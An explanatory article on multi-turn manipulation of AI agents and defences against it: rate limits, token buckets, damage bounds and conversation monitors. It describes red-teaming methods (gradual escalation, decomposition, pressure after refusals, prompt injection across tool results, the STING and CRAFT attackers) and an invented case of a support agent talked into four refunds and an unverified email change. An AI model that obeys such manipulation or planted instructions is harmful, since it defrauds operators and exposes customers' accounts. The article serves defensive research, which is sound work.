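# Rate limits and conversation monitoring as detectors of multi-turn manipulation of AI agents

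## What does an attack look like that no single turn reveals?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools and write text. Unlike a chatbot, an agent with access to a shop's payment system can issue a refund as well as explain the refund policy. Companies use agents for customer support, office work and programming, with tools that send email, query databases or edit files. Each tool call is an *action*. A *turn* is one user message, together with the agent's reply and any actions it takes in response. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of all messages, actions and tool results in one session.

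In *multi-turn manipulation*, a user uses a series of turns to steer an agent into an action its rules forbid. A safeguard that checked each turn separately would block none of them. Two defences take earlier turns into account. A per-action rate limit, enforced outside the model, caps how often the agent may take a given action within a set time or session. A conversation monitor is a separate system that scores the conversation so far.

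### The refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop runs a support agent that may refund up to 50 dollars at a time and change the email address on a customer's account. One customer writes eight messages within an hour.

| Turn | What the customer writes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how refunds work | Explains the policy |
| 2 | Mentions that an item in a recent order arrived scratched | Asks for details |
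| 3 | Describes the scratch and asks for money back | Refunds 50 dollars |
| 4 | Adds that a second item was missing | Refunds 50 dollars |
| 5 | Adds that a third item was broken and spoiled a gift | Refunds 50 dollars |
| 6 | Complains that the whole order has cost a day's work | Apologises |
| 7 | Asks for something in return for the lost day | Refunds 50 dollars |
| 8 | Says the old mailbox is closed and gives a new address | Changes the account's email address |

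The customer leaves with 200 dollars on four unproven claims, and any future password-reset message for the account will go to an unverified address. Each refund stayed within the agent's limit. If the customer had started by asking for 200 dollars, the agent would have had to decline.

But an honest customer could leave almost the same record, since parcels sometimes arrive with several things wrong and people sometimes change their email address. The trajectory is suspicious but not proof, and any defence has to account for that uncertainty.

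### Why a filter on single messages misses it

A common safeguard is a classifier that scores each incoming message and blocks those above a threshold. Because the message is its only input, turn 8 gets the same score whether or not four refunds preceded it. The operator could lower the threshold until the filter blocks turn 8, but it would then block every customer who has moved to a new mailbox.

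Checking actions one at a time has the same problem, since the fourth refund of 50 dollars is identical to the first. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that the harm comes from how permissible steps combine, so a check on one step may find nothing wrong.

### Four patterns

In *gradual escalation*, each request goes slightly further than the last. The customer first complains of a scratch and eventually of a lost day, and the agent judges each new claim after already agreeing to the previous one. A defender would look for this escalation by comparing turns, since no single turn shows it.

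A *decomposition attack* splits a harmful goal into requests that are each acceptable alone. The requests don't have to escalate. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user first asks the agent to list some directories and later asks it to delete everything on the list. *STAC* (2025) describes the same structure in tool use, where a chain of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful action. The evidence of such an attack is in how the steps connect and in what the earlier steps left in files or account settings.

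In *repeated pressure after refusals*, an attacker changes the wording of a refused request, or the excuse for it, and tries again until one version gets through. That version may look unremarkable, but the trajectory shows the refusals before it. A filter that scores one message at a time can't count those refusals. Honest customers also rephrase when an agent misunderstands them, so the count is a weak signal by itself.

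The remaining pattern does not require a dishonest user. *Prompt injection* means planting instructions in text that the agent reads, which it then follows as if they came from its user. An attacker can spread these instructions over several tool results, such as a web page, a document and an email that the agent opens during one task. Wang and colleagues tested agents on ASEval, a benchmark that plants harmful instructions in otherwise innocent tool-using runs. Only about a quarter of the pieces of context in an attacked run carry any sign of the attack. Without a defence, 97 percent of the attacks succeeded against the six open-weight models they tested, which had between 8 and 32 billion parameters. When a shop's monitoring flags a conversation, the customer may therefore be the victim of the attack.

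Real attacks can combine these methods. The refund example is mainly gradual escalation, but it ends with decomposition, because the email change is useful to a thief only in combination with what the account holds.

### How often such attacks succeed

In *Helpful to a Fault*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) from the Swiss university EPFL and other institutions measured how much further an attacker gets by spreading a harmful task over a conversation. Their automated attacker, STING, uses one model to invent an innocent-looking persona and divide the harmful goal into phases. A second model plays the persona and talks to the agent. After every reply, two judge models check whether the agent refused and whether the current phase is complete, and the attacker then either tries again or moves to the next phase.

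The tasks come from AgentHarm, a public set of explicitly malicious agent tasks. Talokar and colleagues used 176 prompts, covering 44 harmful behaviours in four wordings each. Hand-written checks give the agent partial credit for calling the right tools, in the right order, with the right arguments and effects, so a score of 50 does not mean that the agent completed half of the tasks.

| Agent's model | Score, single prompt | Score, multi-turn | Relative change |
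|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | +107.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | +101.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | +98.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | +40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | +10.8% |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gain is small enough that the error ranges of the two scores overlap.

STING had an advantage in this comparison because it could try up to ten plans of up to ten turns each and was scored on its best plan, while the single prompt had one attempt. Some of the gain must come from the extra attempts, but extra attempts alone are not enough. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, could try up to five plans and scored below the single prompt on every model, with 27.0 on Qwen3-Next and 2.2 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. STING still scored 67.8 and 28.0 on those models when it was also limited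 to five plans.

Li and colleagues made a more even comparison. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, presents each of 365 harmful tasks both as a single request and as a sequence of turns with the same goal. The sequences run from two to seven turns and average 3.19. The agents had five real tools: a file system, a web browser, a database, a command line and the note-taking service Notion. A judge model labeled each task as completed, refused or failed, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 93.5 percent of cases.

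Splitting a harmful task across several turns raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks that the agent completes, for all six models, by an average of 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest rise, 27.1 points, to about 72 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the smallest, 8.8 points, but it ended at almost 89 percent and had little room left to rise. Among the models whose multi-turn rates Li and colleagues discuss, GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 51 percent, which was still 14.2 points above its single-request rate.

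Li and colleagues also lengthened the sequences to between five and ten turns on 70 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success increased when they split the task into finer steps, and increased less when they only inserted unrelated chores between the original steps. The second result is a problem for defenders because harmless filler is easy to add and makes the conversation look more ordinary.

About 30 percent of the sequences in MT-AgentRisk are decomposition in the strict sense, splitting the task into parts. The other 70 percent hide the task behind an extra layer, for example by giving a harmful command an innocent name in one turn and calling it by that name in another. In those sequences, an early turn may well contain the harmful content openly, and a sharper filter could in principle find it. Both kinds succeeded about equally often against Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 69 percent for the split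 tasks and 73 percent for the hidden ones.

Both teams also tested existing filters, which gives some measure of how much those filters miss. Talokar and colleagues placed Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for injection and jailbreak attempts, in front of Qwen3-Next. It lowered the multi-turn score by 3.8 percent in English and by an average of 0.7 percent in six other languages. OpenAI's moderation service, applied to both sides' messages, lowered the English score by 12.5 percent. Li and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall, which checks both prompts and the agent's execution, on 100 of their tasks. It reduced attack success by only 3 percent.

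Prompt Guard looks for the wording of jailbreaks, which STING's persona does not need, so part of that failure comes from the choice of filter. A simple safety instruction in the agent's system prompt did much better, with a 38.9 percent reduction in English and a 5.7 percent loss on innocent tasks. The instruction may have helped where the filter did not because the agent reads the whole conversation before each reply, though the comparison does not isolate that cause.

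### Customer-service agents

STING and MT-AgentRisk concern explicitly harmful tasks. The shop's problem is milder and more like the one in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, an IBM study by Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025). Their attacker, CRAFT, reads the company's policy, picks out the rules that block a request, and plans what the customer should claim and leave unsaid. For example, a traveller whose ticket can't be cancelled might claim to have bought insurance, hoping the agent won't check.

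The test had 20 airline cases and 30 retail cases, with four runs of each and up to 30 turns per conversation. In the airline cases, CRAFT got an agent running GPT-4o to take the forbidden action in 70.0 percent of runs. Emotional pressure succeeded in 50.0 percent and a stock jailbreak in 35.0 percent. A simulated user with no strategy, who asked for the forbidden action and kept the conversation going, succeeded in 42.5 percent.

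Much of the risk in the airline cases came from the agent applying its own rules poorly, without any trickery by the customer. In the retail cases the rule was simpler (verify who the customer is before touching the account), and CRAFT succeeded in 6.7 percent of runs against GPT-4o and 46.7 percent against Qwen2.5-70B. A simple rule can therefore protect well, but how well depends heavily on the model.

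CRAFT counts a successful attack the same way whether it used one false claim about insurance in the first message or a story built up over 20 turns, so its numbers do not separate slow manipulation from a single well-chosen lie. The percentages are also rough because they come from only 20 airline cases.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) presents a benchmark of 100 attack scripts in ten service domains, including refunds, rebooking and billing disputes. Airline support was the easiest domain to exploit, and the most consistently effective technique was to split an instruction into innocuous-looking parts that the model then joins together. Although the title refers to agents, the test involved no tools. It scored only the model's first reply to each script, so it doesn't directly measure attacks that develop over a conversation. The results do suggest that models have trouble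 recognizing what a divided request adds up to, even when they see all of it at once.

In all these studies, language models played the attacker or wrote most of the attacks, and the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Success rates may be quite different for agents in use today. The gap in success rates between attacks that use one request and attacks that use many is a more reliable finding, because two teams measured it with different tasks and found it in every model they tried.

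### The Instagram case

A real incident from 2026 looks at first like turn 8 of the refund example. Attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant run by Meta, Instagram's owner. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reported that the attackers could simply ask the assistant to change the email address on an account and then request a password reset. The Obama White House account was among those taken over.

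Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* noted that the number could be lower, because the rightful owners may have requested some of the password resets. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) says the exposure lasted from April 17 to May 31.

The hijacking of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI chatbot took several messages, but it was not multi-turn manipulation, because the first request was already the forbidden one. Republic World's *Hackers Exploit Meta’s AI Chatbot to Hijack High‑Profile Instagram Accounts* describes how the attacker asked for a new address, received a code there, entered it and got the option to reset the password. The attacker did not build up a story over several messages or apply pressure after a refusal.

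Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path skipped the check that the email address given matched the one on file. Meta has an interest in that explanation, and the press reports put more of the blame on the chatbot. In either version, the missing safeguard was a fixed check on one action, which doesn't require reading the conversation. The case does show how valuable an unverified email change can be to a thief.

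### How to measure a detector

The success rates above give the share of attacks that an agent carries out. Measuring how many of those attacks a monitor would notice requires different metrics, which the following invented counts illustrate. A monitor reads 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent conversations | 38 | 912 | 950 |
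| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent conversations that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, here 40 of 78, or about 51 percent. The *base rate* is the share of all conversations that are attacks, here 5 percent. If attacks become rarer, precision falls even if the detection and false-positive rates stay the same.

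A study's false-alarm rate depends on whether it counts conversations or turns. A monitor that scores the trajectory after every turn has eight chances to raise a false alarm in an eight-turn conversation. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent turns and these errors are independent, it will flag about 8 percent of innocent conversations of that length (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077).

Detection rate and false-positive rate both depend on where the operator sets the threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more innocent customers. The area under the curve (*AUC*) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random attack above a random innocent conversation, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means the monitor separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The table's 50 attacks and 950 innocent conversations form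 47,500 pairs. If there are no ties, an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the attack scores higher in 42,750 of them.

In turn 8 of the refund example, if a thief and an honest customer send the same sentence about a closed mailbox, a filter given only that sentence must score them the same. Every such pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them.

A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at the threshold where it is used. In the ASEval tests by Wang and colleagues, their monitor had an AUC of 0.946 on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.943 on Mistral-24B. At the thresholds they set, it flagged no innocent runs on either model, but it caught 85 percent of the attacks on Qwen and only 60 percent on Mistral.

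## How do per-action rate limits work, and what do they stop?

A program enforces a per-action rate limit by checking each tool call before it reaches the payment system or the mail server. It counts how many calls of that kind have already gone through and blocks the new one if there are too many. Because the program doesn't read the conversation, nothing the customer says can change its decision, but it also can't detect an attack that needs an action only once.

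### Three ways to count

A *fixed session cap* starts a counter at zero when a session opens. Each time the agent requests a refund, the program checks whether the counter is below the cap. If it is, the program adds one and allows the refund. Otherwise, it blocks the refund. The counter resets only when a new session begins, so a customer who can open a new chat gets a new allowance.

A *sliding window* counts recent actions, such as the refunds issued in the last 60 minutes. The program stores the time of every refund it lets through. When the agent requests another, the program discards entries older than 60 minutes and blocks the refund if the number remaining has reached the cap. A simpler method, the fixed window, resets the count every hour on the hour. With a cap of three, an attacker could get three refunds at 10:59 and three more at 11:01.

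A *token bucket* holds an allowance that refills gradually. (These tokens have nothing to do with the pieces of text, also called tokens, that a language model reads and writes.) The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens per hour. Each refund uses up one token, and the program blocks a refund when less than a whole token is left. The program only needs to store the last level and the time it was current, because it can calculate the new level when a request arrives:

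level now = min(B, last level + r × hours elapsed)

B determines how many actions can happen in a quick burst, and r determines the pace over the long run.

The following table applies all three to the refund example from the previous section, with clock times added. After the fourth refund request, the customer opens a new session and tries three more times.

| Refund requested at | Session cap of 3 | Sliding window, 3 per hour | Token bucket, B = 3, r = 1 per hour |
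|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed (level 3.00) |
| 10:12 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed (2.12) |
| 10:20 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed (1.25) |
| 10:40 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked (0.58) |
| 11:06, new session | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed (1.02) |
| 11:13 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked (0.13) |
| 11:21 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked (0.27) |

All three methods block the fourth refund. But by 11:21, the session cap and the sliding window have each allowed six refunds, and the bucket has allowed four. The operator could tighten the sliding window to one refund per hour, but that would block an honest customer who reports two damaged items at once. A bucket can allow that burst and still keep the long-run rate low.

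An agent can issue several tool calls at once, which causes a problem for all three methods. If two refund requests both read a count of two under a cap of three before either updates it, both go through. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that avoids this by reserving the allowance before it sends a call and reconciling the reservation afterwards. If a call's outcome is unknown, for example after a timeout, the gateway keeps the reservation and does not blindly resend the call. This would also keep the shop from paying a refund twice.

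### Whose actions to count

The operator also has to decide whose actions share a counter. Each choice leaves a different way around the limit.

| One counter for each | What it limits | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Repetition within one conversation | Opens a new conversation |
| User | Repetition across one person's sessions | Logs in as someone else |
| Account | Everything done to one account, whoever asks | Moves on to another account |
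| Recipient | Emails or payments to one destination | Uses several destinations |

These counters can run at the same time, and an action has to pass all of them. The recipient counter is especially useful against prompt injection, where the user may be behaving normally. If planted instructions make the agents of 30 employees each forward one document to the same outside address, every per-user count is one, but the count for that address is 30.

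*Input threats*, a guide from the security organisation OWASP to attacks that reach an AI system through its inputs, recommends a limit for each identifiable user, API key or session, plus an overall cap across all users. When the operator can't establish identity, it recommends applying the individual limit to the network address or device instead. In the Instagram case, each victim's account needed only one email change, so a per-account counter would have stayed at one. The attack affected 20,225 people over about six weeks, or roughly 450 a day. Whether an overall cap would have caught that depends on how many email changes the assistant made on a normal day.

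### Why a limit on messages is not enough

Many chat services already limit how many messages a user may send, but this doesn't limit an agent's actions, because a message can trigger any number of tool calls, or none. The refund example took eight messages within an hour, which no ordinary message limit would block. OWASP advises limiting both an agent's tool calls and how often someone may query the model, with tighter limits for agents that process untrusted content.

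Message limits work well against attacks that need many attempts. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions. At one per minute, the attack takes about 167 hours, which gives the operator a week to notice it. The same limit would add only about three minutes to a multi-turn manipulation as short as those Li and colleagues tested.

### Why the counter sits outside the model

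The operator could instead write "no more than three refunds per customer" into the agent's instructions. The agent would have to count refunds from the conversation, where the customer can claim that an earlier refund never arrived or that a supervisor has waived the rule. In a long conversation, the early refunds may no longer be in the text the model receives. A counter in a separate program avoids both problems, as long as the agent can reach the payment system only through that program.

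Chen and colleagues meet that condition by keeping every tool's credentials in the gateway, so the agent cannot call a tool directly. The gateway also ties each budget to a subtask that the operator defined in advance. The agent cannot get a new budget by restarting, retrying or renaming its work, and it cannot release the next budget by claiming that it has finished.

Test results also suggest that operators should not rely on a model to stop by itself. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied compromised tools that run up an agent's bill. In 11 runs of one such attack on Llama-3.3-70B, some ended almost at once and others went on for a long time. The amount of text processed, relative to the first call, had a standard deviation about three times its mean.

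External limits may be uncommon in practice. Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and found signs of a limit on calls, text or spending in only 71. The search probably undercounts, because it looked for typical code patterns in the tool servers. Operators may enforce limits elsewhere, including in the host program that runs the agent, which Zhang and colleagues argue is the right place for them.

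### The limit as a hard stop

An operator can use a limit to cap the damage without ever working out who is an attacker. Suppose that T hours pass between the first fraudulent refund and the moment someone discovers the fraud and stops it. The bucket holds at most B tokens at the start and gains at most rT more before discovery. Each refund uses one token, so the attacker gets at most B + rT refunds. If no refund can exceed V dollars, then

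loss ≤ V(B + rT)

If a token bucket holds 3 refunds and refills at 1 per hour, each refund is at most 50 dollars, and the manipulation is discovered after 6 hours, the loss is at most 50 × (3 + 6) = 450 dollars. The sliding window of three per hour would allow 18 refunds, or 900 dollars, in the same six hours. A session cap doesn't limit the total loss unless the number of sessions is also limited.

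Time to discovery matters most in long-running fraud. The Instagram exposure lasted about 44 days, or 1,056 hours. Over that time, the same bucket would allow 1,059 refunds worth $52,950, and reducing B from 3 to 1 would save only $100. An operator who expects slow discovery therefore has to lower the refill rate or add a second, slower limit, such as ten refunds per month.

The bound holds however persuasive the attacker is and whichever model the agent runs on, but it covers only the counted action and one bucket. If an attacker controls ten accounts with a bucket each, the possible loss is ten times as large. In the refund example, the bucket blocks the fourth refund, so the customer leaves with 150 dollars instead of 200, but the email change still goes through. A separate bucket for email changes would still allow the first one, because it must hold at least one token for anyone to be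 able to change an address.

A hard stop also blocks honest customers, such as someone with four broken items. The shop can soften this by passing the fourth claim to a member of staff rather than rejecting it.

### The limit as an alarm

A count can also be evidence. Six refunds on one account in a day may be a loss the shop can afford but still be unusual enough for someone to review. OWASP recommends logging every breach of a limit and treating it as a possible incident. It also describes *unwanted input series handling*, which means looking for suspicious patterns across a user's inputs that no single input shows. One pattern it lists is a volume of use far above normal for one person in a given period.

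The hard stop and the alarm need separate thresholds. An operator sets the hard stop based on the loss it can bear and the alarm based on what innocent users do. For the alarm, it can follow OWASP's advice for detectors of unusual input, which is to run the detector on normal use and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms.

The simplest model of normal use is the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many events occur in a period when they happen independently at a steady average rate. If an account averages λ refunds per day, the probability of exactly k refunds in a day is

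P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Suppose a marketplace for business customers has 100,000 accounts that each average two refunds per day, all of them innocent. For each threshold, adding up every account's probability of exceeding it gives the expected number of false alarms.

| Alarm when refunds in a day exceed | Share of account-days flagged | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 14,288 |
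| 5 | 1.66% | 1,656 |
| 6 | 0.45% | 453 |
| 7 | 0.11% | 110 |
| 8 | 0.02% | 24 |

An alarm that triggers above six refunds produces about 450 false alarms per day, which a review team might manage. But it would miss the attack in the refund example, which contains only four refunds. To catch that attack, the marketplace would have to set the alarm to trigger above three refunds and investigate more than 14,000 innocent accounts every day.

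The same four refunds would stand out in a shop where refunds are rare. If accounts average one refund every ten days, the Poisson model predicts that about 0.4 in 100,000 accounts will have four or more in a day. A high count is therefore much stronger evidence of manipulation when the action is one that innocent users seldom need.

### Why real use sets off more alarms

Real customers differ, and their refunds don't arrive independently. Both facts produce more high counts than the Poisson model predicts.

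Suppose that nine accounts in ten average 1.5 refunds per day and the tenth averages 6.5. The overall average is still two. An alarm that goes off above six refunds a day now flags 4.8 percent of account-days, or about 4,800 per day instead of 450, and nearly all of them come from the busy accounts. A busy account would set off the alarm almost every other day. A thief using a quiet account could take six refunds a day, four times its average, without setting it off.

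Separate thresholds largely solve this problem. If the operator sets the alarm above 5 for quiet accounts and above 14 for busy ones, the total falls back to about 430 per day. But a thief who takes over a busy account can then make 14 refunds in a day unnoticed.

Refunds also come in clusters. One crushed parcel can lead to three claims within ten minutes, and a bad week at a courier company raises the rate for everyone. If the average rises from two to three refunds per day after a holiday, an alarm for more than six refunds flags about 3,350 accounts per day instead of about 450, even if all customers have the same average. The shop could reduce the effect of repeated claims by counting all claims on one parcel as a single event. To account for a general rise in refunds, it could compare each account with the others on the same day. The shop should base the threshold on recorded counts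 and use the Poisson figure as a lower estimate of the false alarms.

Blocked attempts should be counted separately. An agent that keeps requesting refunds after the limit has blocked it may be responding to a customer who keeps pushing, and OWASP lists high denial rates and sessions approaching their limits among the signals to watch. However, this count includes only requests that reach the gateway. If the agent declines in the chat, it makes no tool call, so an action counter does not record the customer's repeated pressure.

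### How caps and budgets performed in tests

Researchers have tested caps mainly against attacks that waste an operator's money or computing power. In these attacks, a malicious tool keeps the agent busy or feeds it large amounts of text, and the operator pays for every token the model processes.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested a limit on text tokens per session and a limit on tool calls. They ran six language models in a simulated agent on 464 queries, while a malicious tool server drew the agent into long chains of extra calls. An attack succeeded if the agent made the extra calls and still completed the user's task. Even under tight limits, the success rate stayed high for most models, because the attack used as much of the allowance as it could.

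The limits capped the cost of each attack by stopping it, but they did not work as a detector. The alternatives did worse. Classifiers that checked the full run for unsafe content flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks, so the cost was unlimited in nearly every case.

Zhou and colleagues reported how often the attack still succeeded under each limit but did not report how many ordinary tasks the limits interrupted. The limits may have interrupted few, since ordinary queries averaged at most about 1,300 output tokens and attacked ones averaged more than 57,000. A limit between those figures would not interrupt most ordinary queries. But each query needed only one tool, and real tasks vary much more in length.

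Zhang and colleagues did measure the harm to legitimate work. They studied an attack they call *denial of wallet*, in which a compromised tool returns padded text, the agent keeps it in its conversation, and the operator pays for it again at every later call. They tested three presets.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
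| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending, in dollars | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Here a turn is one step of the agent's loop, not one message from a user. Each preset also limits the amount of text sent to the model and includes an alarm for sudden growth. The moderate preset's alarm stops a run if the input grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one step, or if that growth exceeds both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first input.

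The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against each preset, and every preset stopped all 41. The call caps contributed very little. The growth alarm fired first in 40 cases, and the text limit fired first in the other. In tests on six sample attacks, removing the call caps left the cost unchanged, while removing the growth alarm made five of the attacks 4 to 15 times as expensive before another limit stopped them.

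The call caps became useful when an attacker avoided the growth alarm. Zhang and colleagues constructed seven runs to test the individual limits, including some that added text slowly or spread the calls over several tools. None cost more than $0.105 under the full moderate preset. Recorded and constructed attacks can't react to being blocked, however. In 25 live sessions, the limits stopped 23 attacks before the next paid call, and the model provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

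The call caps' moderate preset interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows with 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn, because it allows only five consecutive turns with tool calls. The moderate growth alarm interrupted only 2 of 1,050 ordinary scenarios, but those scenarios averaged about three turns, so they would not have revealed the problem with long tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that the cap on consecutive turns applies only when the retained text is also growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the system still stopped all 41 attacks. Because they developed the rule on those same workflows, the result may look somewhat better than it would on new ones. The spending limit still stopped 7 of the 60 workflows.

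A separate test compared two spending limits on 24 legitimate workflows, with the other limits switched off. The agent completed 13 workflows with a fixed budget of $0.10. It completed 22 with a budget that started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reached milestones that the host program verified. The second policy also allowed more spending, so the test can't isolate the effect of the milestones. A fixed budget of $0.16 might have done as well on legitimate work, but it would also have given every attacker the full amount.

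### Budgets fitted to the task

Chen and colleagues set the budget for each subtask from legitimate runs of similar tasks. For each training task, they record the highest number of text tokens that any subtask needed. They take the 95th percentile of those maxima, raise it based on how far the estimate fell short on held-out tasks, and add a 2 percent margin. If a subtask's first request is unusually large, its budget is based on that request instead. When a subtask uses up its budget, the system can draw on a shared reserve of 10 percent of the total, with at most three attempts per run.

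The budgets were tested on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark that includes simulated customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. The comparison agent followed the same task plan without budgets. When there was no attack, the budgets had little effect on the overall success rate. It was 0.76 with and without them on Qwen3.8-Flash, and 0.86 with them against 0.83 without on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In individual domains, the rate rose or fell by up to ten percentage points, but the largest change was in the airline domain, which had only 20 test tasks.

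Under attack, the benefit depended on how the attack worked. These are the results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Reduction in text tokens used | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|
| Padding added after up to four tool calls | 22.5% | −14 points |
| One oversized tool result | 76.9% | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 5.1% | +5 points |

The budgets worked best against a single huge result and did little against false errors, which cause only slightly more work. In the first row, task success fell from 57 to 43 percent, so a budget that limits an attacker can also block the customer's task.

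Across all intensities, the agent completed 58, 64 and 55 percent of tasks under the three attacks with the reserve, and 21, 23 and 31 percent without it. A system that stops at the limit therefore fails many tasks under attack, and a small, finite second chance recovers many of them. A refund agent, for example, could restart from the verified order record while the same refund counter keeps running.

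### What these tests say about manipulation

In all three studies, the harm is the volume itself. To run up a bill, an attacker has to make the agent use text, calls or money, which the operator can measure, so some counter must eventually reach its limit. Zhang and colleagues make this argument explicitly for their own limits. The argument doesn't hold for manipulation, because a forbidden action can be a single ordinary-looking call.

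The refund example contains five actions, so even the strict preset, which allows ten tool calls in total, would have let it finish. Chen and colleagues also cap tool calls, at 400 per run, which is reasonable protection against endless loops but would permit hundreds of refunds. To affect manipulation, a limit has to count the risky action separately from harmless calls such as looking up an order.

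None of the three studies measured how many multi-turn manipulations a limit would flag, so 41 attacks out of 41 is not a detection rate for multi-turn manipulation. Few studies of agent security cover weaknesses at the level of actions, such as tool misuse. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 4.7 percent dealt with such weaknesses. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

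Some findings should still carry over to customer service. Attackers in *Beyond Max Tokens* used whatever the limit allowed, and a thief who learns that a shop permits three refunds will probably ask for three. The operator should therefore treat the limit as an amount it is prepared to lose. The 60 interrupted workflows suggest that a limit could also block honest customers, because a complicated case can need many more actions than a typical one.

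How much an action count could reveal also depends on the attack's pattern. Gradual escalation that repeats one action, such as the four refunds, raises the count. A decomposition attack may use several different actions once each, which leaves every counter at one. The attack in Li and colleagues' directory example may need only one deletion command.

### When one action is enough

The main objection to frequency limits is that they cannot stop an attack that needs only one action, because any usable limit has to allow the first. Changing the email address on a valuable account, transferring a large sum or deleting a database may each take one call. OWASP acknowledges that rate limits do not affect attacks that succeed in a single try. Defenders can respond in three ways, each of which adds a control that does not count actions.

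The operator can limit the value of each action, since the damage bound depends on V and means little if the agent can issue a refund of any size. The operator can also let the bucket hold dollars instead of actions. A bucket with a capacity of 150 dollars and a refill of 50 dollars per hour gives the same bound of 450 dollars over six hours, but an honest customer with five claims of 10 dollars each would no longer hit the limit. The program should reserve the amount before it sends the refund. The spending limit in the denial-of-wallet tests checked the total only after each call, so one run reached 0.105 dollars against a limit of 0.10 dollars.

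Value limits work only for actions with a price. An email change has no obvious dollar value, and the damage from a deletion command depends on what it deletes. For such actions, the operator can require approval, which amounts to a cap of zero until someone outside the conversation agrees. OWASP recommends human checkpoints before irreversible steps. For an email change, the checkpoint could be a code sent to the old address, with staff handling customers who have lost access to it.

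If a shop handles 1,000 email changes a day and reviewing each one before approval takes three minutes, the reviews take 50 hours of work a day. A reviewer who sees only the request for a new address can judge it no better than a single-message filter can, so the shop has to show the reviewer the earlier refunds too.

The remaining response is to fit the quota to the task. A customer who contacts the shop about a scratched item doesn't need an email change, so the quota for email changes can be zero during a refund request. Chen and colleagues use a similar approach in their system. Before a run starts, the host program fixes a plan of subtasks and the tools allowed in each, and the agent can't add subtasks. The host opens the next subtask only after checking the actual business records. The shop could likewise allow one refund per item in the order and require a record of the damage before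 releasing another.

Such a quota would have blocked the email change in the refund example, at least until the customer opened a separate request with its own checks. But *Bounded Autonomy* measured text tokens and completed tasks, not how often a customer could talk the agent into a forbidden action. The approach also depends on the operator knowing in advance what each task requires, which is realistic for refunds and rebookings. It is much harder to set a quota for an office assistant that may have to search files, write to colleagues and change a calendar within the same request, because almost any action could be part of the job.

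## How can weak signals from many turns be added into one score?

An operator who can't list in advance which actions a task needs has to judge the conversation itself. One method that takes little compute is to give each turn a suspicion score and combine the scores with arithmetic, instead of asking a language model to read the whole conversation. Averaging the scores, the most obvious way to combine them, doesn't work.

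### Why averaging fails

Suppose a classifier scores each turn between 0 and 1, and the operator flags a conversation at 0.7. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after four turns and still 0.5 after forty. Giving later turns more weight doesn't help, because the weights cancel:

(w₁ × 0.5 + w₂ × 0.5 + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …) = 0.5

The average of a conversation's turn scores can't exceed the highest one, so a monitor that averages them can't flag any conversation that a single-turn filter with the same threshold would miss. It also misses some that the filter would catch, such as one with a single turn at 0.9 and nine at zero, which averages 0.09.

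Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, scored nine hand-written attacks with a weighted average. In five of them, every user message contained a suspicious phrase, but their averages were between 0.3 and 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7.

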